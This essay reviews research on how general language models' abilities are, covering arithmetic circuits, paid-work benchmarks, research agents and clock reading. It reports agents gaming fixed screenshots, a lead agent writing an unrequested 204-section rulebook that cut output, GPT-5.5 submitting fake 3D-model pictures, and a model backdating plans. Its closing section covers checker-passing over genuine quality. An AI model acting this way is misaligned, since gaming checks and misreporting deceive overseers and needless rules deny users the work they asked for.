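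The researchers gave the model the true force at 1% of the positions of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other positions poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. In five samples, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method with access to the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

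A similar experiment with the board game Othello had a more mixed result. After training on lists of moves, the models' top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves. It had apparently learned little more about the position than it needed to predict moves. Much of what the transformer had learned about the board still carried over to a new task. It learned to tell which colour had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without the earlier training.

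In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result largely to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins were no more similar than those for distant bins, so the model had to learn which positions were close together before it could calculate distances. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space.

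The researchers replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces, as Newton's theory requires. The original failure was therefore not a fixed limit of transformers. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they shortened the context. Language models normally have very long contexts, and in this experiment a long context led to curve fitting.

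Newton's law is also a demanding standard, since people can catch balls all their lives without working out the law of gravity. The model that fitted ellipses had learned a compact and correct rule, though one that does not describe forces.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt labelled the forces only as "outcomes", and most of the predictions were poor. The models were trained on plenty of physics and can state Newton's law, so their failure was in recognizing it in unlabelled numbers. This is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes that AI will discover new laws, but it differs from never having learned the law.

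### How language models add

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reverse-engineers how four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, do simple arithmetic. The researchers gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. A large change in the model's answer meant that the component was important for the calculation.

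In the smaller Llama model, a small set of neurons, about 200 in each of 16 layers, accounted for most of the arithmetic performance. Nikankin and colleagues identified a simple rule for when a neuron responds in 91% of these cases. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others responded when the first number was even. Each neuron makes certain answers slightly more likely, and together they usually make the right answer the most likely.

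Suppose a model computes 226 − 68 using three rules. One favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and the third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three. The model reaches it without borrowing or carrying, though no single rule is enough to determine it.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. On problems the model got wrong, the applicable rules together supported the correct answer too weakly. The researchers had expected too few rules to apply to these problems, but on average more applied than to problems the model got right. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following an algorithm or memorizing sums.

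This is good evidence about models that are now old and that had to answer without writing out any steps. These models also read every number up to some limit as a single symbol, so their input didn't show the separate digits that the school method works on. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Narrowing down an answer by its size and remainder is a sound method if the rules are reliable, but some of the models' rules miss cases they should cover.

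Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found similar rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024, and reported them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for the model out of more interpretable units called features. They traced which features led to an answer, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model. For 36 + 59, they found a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

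The same feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict an observation's end time. The observation began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted minute 45. The feature is also active in academic references. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, and its volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

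That last experiment is the most persuasive, because it shows that the model uses the addition feature to work out a date. It also shows that a narrow rule can be part of a general ability. "Six plus nine ends in five" is a very narrow rule, which children learn by heart, but the model applies it wherever a sum is needed, even when the text contains no plus sign.

### Shared machinery

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both language-specific and language-independent circuits. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. There would be little reason for this overlap if the model had learned each language separately. The language-independent circuits are also more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, which suggests that sharing across languages increases as models improve, although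 two models are weak evidence for a trend.

Shared parts and shortcuts can contribute to the same answer. When Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active and lead to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does use the intermediate step, but they also found a shortcut operating alongside it. A test that only records "Austin" can't show how much each contributed.

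In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic make the broader claim that language models have developed something similar to what global workspace theory describes in the human brain. The theory is an account of how the brain makes information consciously accessible. It holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses, while most processing stays automatic.

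*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how a model's internal activity affects its eventual output, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes these concepts as lying in a band of the model's middle layers.

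A common workspace would be considerable evidence for generality, because the model could use any concept in it for many tasks, much as Haiku uses one addition feature for dates and tables. But the model might still use the shared information badly, and most of the processing happens outside the workspace, where the model could still rely on narrow rules. It would help to know whether a model that recommends walking to the car wash has the car's location in its workspace when it answers. A missing location would suggest a lapse in attention, which is a less fundamental problem than failing to use a location that is there.

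The finding is recent, and outside checks are limited. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the brain theory, so they are well placed to judge the comparison, but they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still in progress, and their questions led to some of the changes. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It also notes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, which is a separate question from how general its abilities are.

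### The fractured-representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training tends to fracture a model's knowledge of a single concept into separate pieces for different contexts, instead of producing shared machinery. They also suspect that these pieces are entangled with unrelated ones, so that changing one thing disturbs another. They compare this to messy code with the same logic copied into many files.

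Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull. They compared two small neural networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by the standard method to copy the Picbreeder skull, and the two pictures look identical.

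Each neuron's activity in these networks can be displayed as a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up its skull. The Picbreeder network represented left-right symmetry early and used it for both halves of the face. Changing a single one of its weights could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. The trained network built the two halves separately, with no sign of symmetry before the final layer, and changing its weights produced meaningless distortions.

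It is not clear what the contrast between the two skulls implies for language models. A network that only has to reproduce one picture gains little from learning that faces are symmetric, whereas a model that predicts enormous amounts of text could benefit a lot from learning a rule once and reusing it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on vast numbers of skulls might unify its knowledge, but they didn't test this. The two skull networks also differed in several ways, since the Picbreeder network grew from simpler ones and people chose every step.

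For language models, their evidence consists mostly of odd answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. In spring 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape doing the same. These failures would be expected if the models had separate procedures for different objects, but a few trials can't rule out simpler explanations, such as an ape's hand being harder to draw.

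GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that this may only mean better coverage, with the fractures still underneath. That's possible, but if right answers aren't evidence against the hypothesis, wrong answers shouldn't be strong evidence for it, and the question has to be settled by looking inside the models. Kumar and colleagues worry, among other things, that a model might have one kind of arithmetic for calculus and another for physics. Haiku uses the same addition feature for astronomy and journal references, which is evidence against this, at least for simple sums. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless cite Haiku in their favour, because it adds 36 and 59 partly by a rule that "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". The model's arithmetic seems to be made of pieces, but it reuses them widely.

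Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractures may come partly from the order in which models learn. People learn arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both at once, so it might develop makeshift arithmetic just for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use. People can also reorganise what they know, as when somebody with two maps realises that they show the same place. Kumar and colleagues see no clear equivalent in language models. If they are right, developers might have to change the order or method of training, because more data could just hide the fractures. But more data could also help, since small networks sometimes switch from memorising examples to using a general rule after long training, a process called grokking. Nobody knows when this would happen in a large model.

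### What the methods can miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it reveals only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The published examples come from these successes, so if neat mechanisms are easier to trace than messy ones, which seems likely, the examples make the model look better organized than it is. Nikankin and colleagues' study of Llama's arithmetic could be biased the other way. They matched single neurons to rules people would recognize, so they could have missed a more unified method spread over many neurons.

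Researchers have also traced only a small set of tasks, including sums, capitals, rhymes and a few textbook diagnoses, mostly in models from 2024 or earlier and mostly for a single step of output. Leading models now write long chains of reasoning and run programs before they answer, so they can check their arithmetic and catch mistakes. We can infer very little about how Astra helped to find a proof about primes from how Haiku adds two numbers.

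Researchers also lack a human baseline. They can't switch off a person's neurons one rule at a time, so nobody knows how fractured a generally intelligent adult's knowledge is. People do use heuristics. For example, someone adding 36 and 59 in their head might add 36 and 60, then subtract one. Kumar and colleagues also accept that people may hold several versions of an idea at once while they work out which is best.

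An adult who doesn't trust a quick answer can usually fall back on a slower method, such as writing the sum out in columns. Bhatia's model had no such fallback and was over 97% confident in its mistakes. A language model that reasons at length has a slower method, but it helps only if the model detects when its quick rules are unreliable.

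## Performance in real work

At work, a single unnoticed mistake can spoil a job that a model has otherwise done well. Paid work should also help separate the two main readings, since the scattered-gaps reading predicts failures with a few recurring causes, while the different-competence reading predicts failures with varied causes. Researchers can estimate a model's suitability for a job from its cognitive profile, as Prunty and colleagues did, but giving the model the job and having professionals judge the result is more direct.

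### Consultants with and without GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the 2023 paper that introduced the "jagged frontier", tested people working with a model rather than a model alone. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They first measured each consultant's performance, then randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

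One assignment was to develop a new product and plan how to bring it to market. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher in quality. The half who had done worse at the start improved by 31%, and the better half by 11%. These figures come from the version of the study published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, as reported in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

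The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required consultants to combine spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of them got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. The two AI groups averaged about 65%, 19 percentage points below the group without AI.

GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants followed it to the wrong conclusion. Oddly, the group given advice on prompting did worst. The advice may have made them trust GPT-4 more, but the scores don't show why they did worse.

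Because the groups were random, we can be fairly confident that GPT-4 caused both the gains and the losses. But with only one assignment of each kind, we can't tell how much of a consultant's work is like the brand case. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a current model might well find the clue, so the 19 points are a poor guide to how AI affects consultants' accuracy today. The experiment also found that experienced professionals, doing work much like their daily work, often couldn't tell that a polished answer was wrong, and that finding is probably less dated.

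### Two tests of paid work

In October 2025, two tests of models working on their own gave very different impressions of how much paid work AI could do.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the spreadsheet, slide deck or other deliverable that the professional produced. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. They judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, to be at least as good as the professional's. The result is more credible because OpenAI was reporting that a competitor's model had beaten its own. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, though, since Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself by name.

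*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, including animated videos, architectural drawings, 3D product designs and small games. Most were past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and whether it met the client's brief as well as the freelancer's did. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

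| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| A task | One request for a piece of professional work | A whole freelance project |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, comparing unlabelled work | Three evaluators, who know which version is the freelancer's |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |
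| Best launch result | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Length can't fully explain the gap, although the freelance projects are longer and errors can compound over the hours of a job, as they do over the moves of a long Tower of Hanoi solution. If a model succeeds on 47.6% of seven-hour jobs, and every hour carries the same risk of a mistake that spoils the job, its chance of completing an 11.5-hour job is about 30%. Half of the freelance projects take 11.5 hours or less, so the model should complete at least 15% of the whole collection. This calculation is crude, because GDPval tasks vary in length and a preference for one deliverable isn't quite the same as success, but 15% is far above the observed 2.5%.

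Results also depended on the kind of work. Agents did well on a few projects that involved editing audio, designing logos, writing reports or coding interactive charts. Many of the failures were in work that someone has to check by looking or listening. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house changed appearance from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to deficits in abilities on the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which supports the scattered-gaps reading. But Hendrycks worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

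Context probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. GDPval puts the full context in the request, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left some of it out. But the freelance briefs also contain enough information to finish the job, and the index excludes projects that require talking to the client. The main difference is that good design is hard to specify in a brief, so the freelance projects depend more on judging what a client would accept.

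The Remote Labor Index also has a stricter standard of completion than GDPval. In a GDPval comparison, a model can win with a flawed report if the professional's report has worse flaws. A client who ordered a complete set of drawings won't accept half of them, however good they are, and 35.7% of the AI deliverables in the Remote Labor Index were incomplete.

The evaluators for the index agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for the experts in GDPval. The higher figure doesn't by itself show better judging, because nearly all the projects failed. Two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

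An unreliable model can still save time if its user recognises bad work. Someone who spends an hour checking each seven-hour job and redoes 52% of them needs an average of 1 + 0.52 × 7 ≈ 4.6 hours per job instead of seven. The consultants with the brand case lost accuracy because they accepted answers they should have redone.

Some of the models' failures to check their work were easy to fix. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told it to inspect its work, including by converting files to images. The share of runs in which it looked at its deliverables rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. GPT-5 could already see the faults when it looked for them. But its win rate against the professionals rose by only five percentage points, so most of the remaining losses had other causes.

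### Progress on whole projects

Agents have since become much better at freelance projects. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this as a substantial increase over earlier models in the automation of real freelance work. The best agent still failed to complete about five in six projects.

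According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of 240 projects. The agent had completed 35 of them, so its score would be 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22, and that would still be the best result.

Part of the improvement over 2025 came from the harness. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, now checks the files against the brief and sends faulty work back until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The budget was up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more per word. The comparison between July's models and Manus is therefore between whole systems and doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

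The researchers also tried to replace the human evaluators with AI. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly, but they overestimated Opus 4.8's success rate by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5's by nearly 3. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Judging the work takes many of the same skills as doing it, so a model that can't do a job may also be unable to tell that another model has failed at it.

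Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that AI can take over a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Employees often have to find out what the task is, whom to ask and which of last month's files are still relevant.

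Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees.

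A model can earn many points and still fall short of an employer's standard because points reward partial success. A research plan might earn most of the points for its background and method, but if it proposes an experiment that can't answer the question, a manager will send it back. Adding up points is like averaging an uneven profile, while the employer's standard is closer to the profile's lowest score. Epoch AI is a single research organisation, however, and its work may be unusually hard or easy for models.

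### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 3 hours. The 50% figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

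A model can therefore have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two working days and still fail one in five of the tasks that take a person a morning. The 80% figure is often more useful to an employer, but even an 80% success rate is far too low for work that nobody checks.

The gap between the two horizons is also larger than a steady risk of mistakes would produce. If the risk were the same in every hour, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. The measured 3 hours suggests that failures don't depend on length alone. The model fails some fairly short tasks and completes some much longer ones, as we would expect from a jagged profile. Faulty tasks or poor estimates of how long the tasks take people could also widen the gap, so this is only modest evidence.

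Task length is an even poorer guide to difficulty for AI outside software. 新智元 reports that tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI in fields such as programming, but that this pattern doesn't hold on the Remote Labor Index. A model's 16-hour time horizon in programming therefore doesn't mean it has an even chance of completing a 16-hour job in animation or architecture. People's time horizons also vary by field, but a professional's record on long jobs is normally good evidence of how they would do on shorter jobs in the same field.

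### Research without a clear finish line

Programming tasks usually come with a way to check the result, but research often doesn't because part of the job is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model trained for such data may fail.

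The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

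The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five hours. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that something is impossible. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

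The agents also had AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, including that one agent had picked its examples by hand. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started over with fresh copies of themselves that had no memory of the failed approach, but they almost never did.

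This helps explain why a critic could be useful on freelance projects but accomplished so little here. An agent can fix a video that is too short or a file that won't open and keep the rest of its work, but if the basic idea of a study is weak, it has to throw most of the work away.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. The model found better data but produced another negative result with weak experiments. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the same failures occurred with a different model and different software, so a defect in the first setup is unlikely to be their main cause.

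There are good reasons not to generalise too far from this study, which covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to deliver a paper, so they couldn't report that they had failed. NeurIPS rejects most human submissions, and nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days for comparison. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The models tested are no longer the newest, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

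Even so, the contrast between the agent's engineering and its research is hard to dismiss, because in the same week it kept hundreds of experiments running without recognizing that they were the wrong ones.

### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the experiment with consultants, found a similar weakness in a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. He tried it before its launch and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on his blog One Useful Thing on 9 November 2026. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. Even by this definition, he calls the model only "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

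Mollick had already used that phrase in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison quoted. He meant then that the models were superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. He now thinks the unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists mainly of simple errors and invented facts.

Some of the successes are easy to verify. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games that ran on the first try.

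Other projects went less smoothly. Mollick asked for a website based on a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, with 15 weeks of material and tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a childish game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

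Mollick also had the model carry out a study in his own field, entrepreneurship. The study estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model also wrote some of its supposedly advance plans when it already had earlier results.

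新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes a project in which teams of agents built 328 3D worlds in two days, some very similar to one another. Mollick told the agents to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had. The agents turned this into a contest in which a new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, and teams soon began to improve only what those screenshots showed.

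The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. By the next morning the rules filled an 84-section rulebook, which Mollick hadn't asked for. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words. Approving a single world took almost a day, and output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. Mollick had the model set up another team to review the process from outside, and output rose to more than 30 worlds a day.

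Nearly every project had agents assigned to criticise the work. They found and patched faults, but according to 新智元 none of them checked whether the work was too long, too repetitive or no longer fun, so Mollick had to raise those questions himself. He also pointed out that people build bureaucracies too, and that his vague instruction to polish had led the agents to build this one.

One user's account can show that a model can do something, but not how often it does so. Mollick chose the tasks, had early access and judged most of the results himself, and he didn't give the same tasks to people or other models. He is well qualified to judge a study of new companies, but no human has fully checked this one. He also admits that he sometimes couldn't tell whether the model or his instructions were at fault. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the account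 convincing if one trusts Mollick's honesty, but couldn't afford to test the model himself. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks, which are the ones where Mollick saw the worst lapses in judgment.

Mollick's observation is more convincing because Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in older models, with different tasks and reviewers. In both cases, agents responded to criticism by adding things and rarely checked whether the whole project still made sense. A recurring cause like this fits the scattered-gaps reading better than a long list of unrelated failures would, but the gap is large because it can affect almost any project that lasts for days. It also resembles what Sutskever suspects is missing from current training, a running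 sense of how well things are going. Extra critics may not supply that sense, since Mollick's agents already had critics for nearly everything they did.

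## Whether the gaps close as models improve

Errors of judgment have persisted from one generation of agents to the next, but some well-known weaknesses have largely disappeared. How a gap closes is evidence about its cause. The scattered-gaps reading predicts that one improvement will close several gaps at once, while the different-competence reading predicts that they will close one at a time. Arithmetic, letter counting and clock reading have all been weak spots, but their histories differ.

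### Arithmetic and letter counting

Morris and colleagues note that in 2020 GPT-3 was unreliable at simple arithmetic despite its 175 billion parameters. By 2025 this gap had closed on at least one measure, Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, in which GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics. Letter counting was still a problem in July 2024, when GPT-4o miscounted the r's in "barrier".

Longer reasoning helps with both arithmetic and counting letters. A model that has to answer 4,837 × 692 at once must produce seven digits without any working. If it writes out 4,837 × 2, 4,837 × 90 and 4,837 × 600 and then adds the results, each step is much easier. Counting letters is hard because a model reads text in tokens, so "barrier" may reach it as one or two pieces instead of seven letters. Spelling the word out first gives the model separate letters to count.

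A short program can also do both tasks exactly, and ChatGPT has been able to run programs since 2023. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes much of the improvement in both tasks to larger training sets. Developers introduced all of these changes within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

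Performance on some related tasks improved too. Decoding a shift cipher also requires working letter by letter, and o1's worst results on it were nearly as good as GPT-4's best. OpenAI may have trained o1 on ciphers, so we can't be sure this gain was untargeted. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for adding numbers also helps the model complete tables and academic references. Both cases fit the scattered-gaps reading.

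### Reading clocks

Models have made much less progress on reading clock faces. In *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) tested models on pictures of clocks and yearly calendars and found serious weaknesses with both. They think these tasks require combining precise vision, calculation and logical inference.

Fu and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, a shortage of examples, because clock pictures on the internet mostly show a few popular times such as 10:10. They generated clocks showing every possible time and used some of them to train a version of GPT-4o that had consistently failed on such pictures. Afterwards, it could read new clocks of the same kind fairly well.

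GPT-4.1, a later model, could read these clocks without extra training. Fu and colleagues therefore distorted the clock faces, as in Salvador Dalí's paintings, or made the hands thinner and added arrowheads. They then gave GPT-4.1 extra training with 300 examples from each set. These were its average errors on 150 test clocks of each kind:

| Type of clock | Before extra training | After extra training |
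|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Distorted face | 23.0 minutes | 13.1 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62.1 minutes | 48.2 minutes |

Before the extra training, the error was 16 times as large on clocks with altered hands as on standard clocks. Fu and colleagues didn't test people, but few people would have that much trouble with an arrowhead on a clock hand. The extra training included examples of both kinds of clock, yet it cut the error by 85% on standard clocks and by only 22% on clocks with altered hands.

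On 45 of the clocks with altered hands, GPT-4.1 mixed up the hands and was off by nearly three hours on average. When it told the hands apart, it was still off by about 15 minutes. Yet when a picture contained only an hour hand, the model judged the direction of an altered hand almost as well as a normal one's. It could apparently see where a hand pointed but used this ability less well on a complete clock.

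ClockBench, a harder test, allows a rough comparison over time. The Decoder reported an initial best score of 13.3% in 2025. A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL first with 39.4%, compared with 90.7% for people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a best score of 50.1%. The score for a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 13.3% to 18.9%, so some of this rise may come from changes to the test or its scoring.

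Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have raised the scores. The Qwen model that scored 39.4% answers directly, while a version of the same size that reasons before answering scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scored 11.1%. Perhaps a model that reasons in words can't correct an initial misreading of where the hands point.

Targeted training data helps considerably, but it helps most when it resembles the clocks in the test. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*It's Time to Get It Right*, 2026) collected 12,483 pictures of real clocks and trained Llama-3.2-11B on 7,236 of them. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 1.4% to 46.2%. Training on artificial clocks instead raised it to only 22 or 23%.

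Choi and colleagues also taught the model to reject answers that result from swapping the hands, such as 12:15 for a clock that shows 3:00. This added less than half a percentage point to the score. Counting swapped-hand answers as correct would have raised the final score to only 48.5%, so most of the remaining errors on real photographs have other causes.

Newer models still have trouble reading clocks, especially at unusual times. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), researchers trained an image generator to draw clocks and checked the pictures with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a small program built only to read clocks. For quarter hours such as 7:15, Sol's reading matched the requested time in 71.8% of the pictures and the program's in 77.7%. For times such as 7:23, the program's reading matched in 77.6% of the pictures, Sol's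 in 50.7% and Opus 5's in 46.7%.

The generator drew some clocks wrongly, so these figures aren't accuracy scores. But the program would rarely match the requested time by chance, so Sol must have misread roughly a third or more of the odd-minute clocks that the program read correctly. The language models had to reply with only the time, and they might do better if they could zoom in or measure angles with a program.

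The pattern fits the different-competence reading, because models perform best on the clocks they have probably seen most often. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because clocks in advertisements often show that time.

A single visual weakness could explain some of the errors, though. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, synthsentience reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels but do much worse when it stops short, as an hour hand usually does. synthsentience expects the same problem with speedometers and pressure gauges. If that's right, teaching models to judge where a line points might improve their reading of many kinds of dial at once, while training on more clocks might help only with clocks.

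### Why skills that are easy to check improve faster

Training with verifiable rewards depends on recognizing success. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems and 50 are right. A program that checks them perfectly passes exactly those 50, so training reinforces only correct solutions.

Now suppose the model writes 1,000 business plans, of which 50 are good, and the checker judges any plan correctly 70% of the time. It passes 35 of the good plans and 285 of the bad ones, so only 11% of the plans that training reinforces are good, compared with 5% of all the plans. The model can still learn something from this, but it mostly learns to write plans that the checker passes, whether or not they are good. A more accurate checker may be very slow, because it can take years to find out whether a business plan worked.

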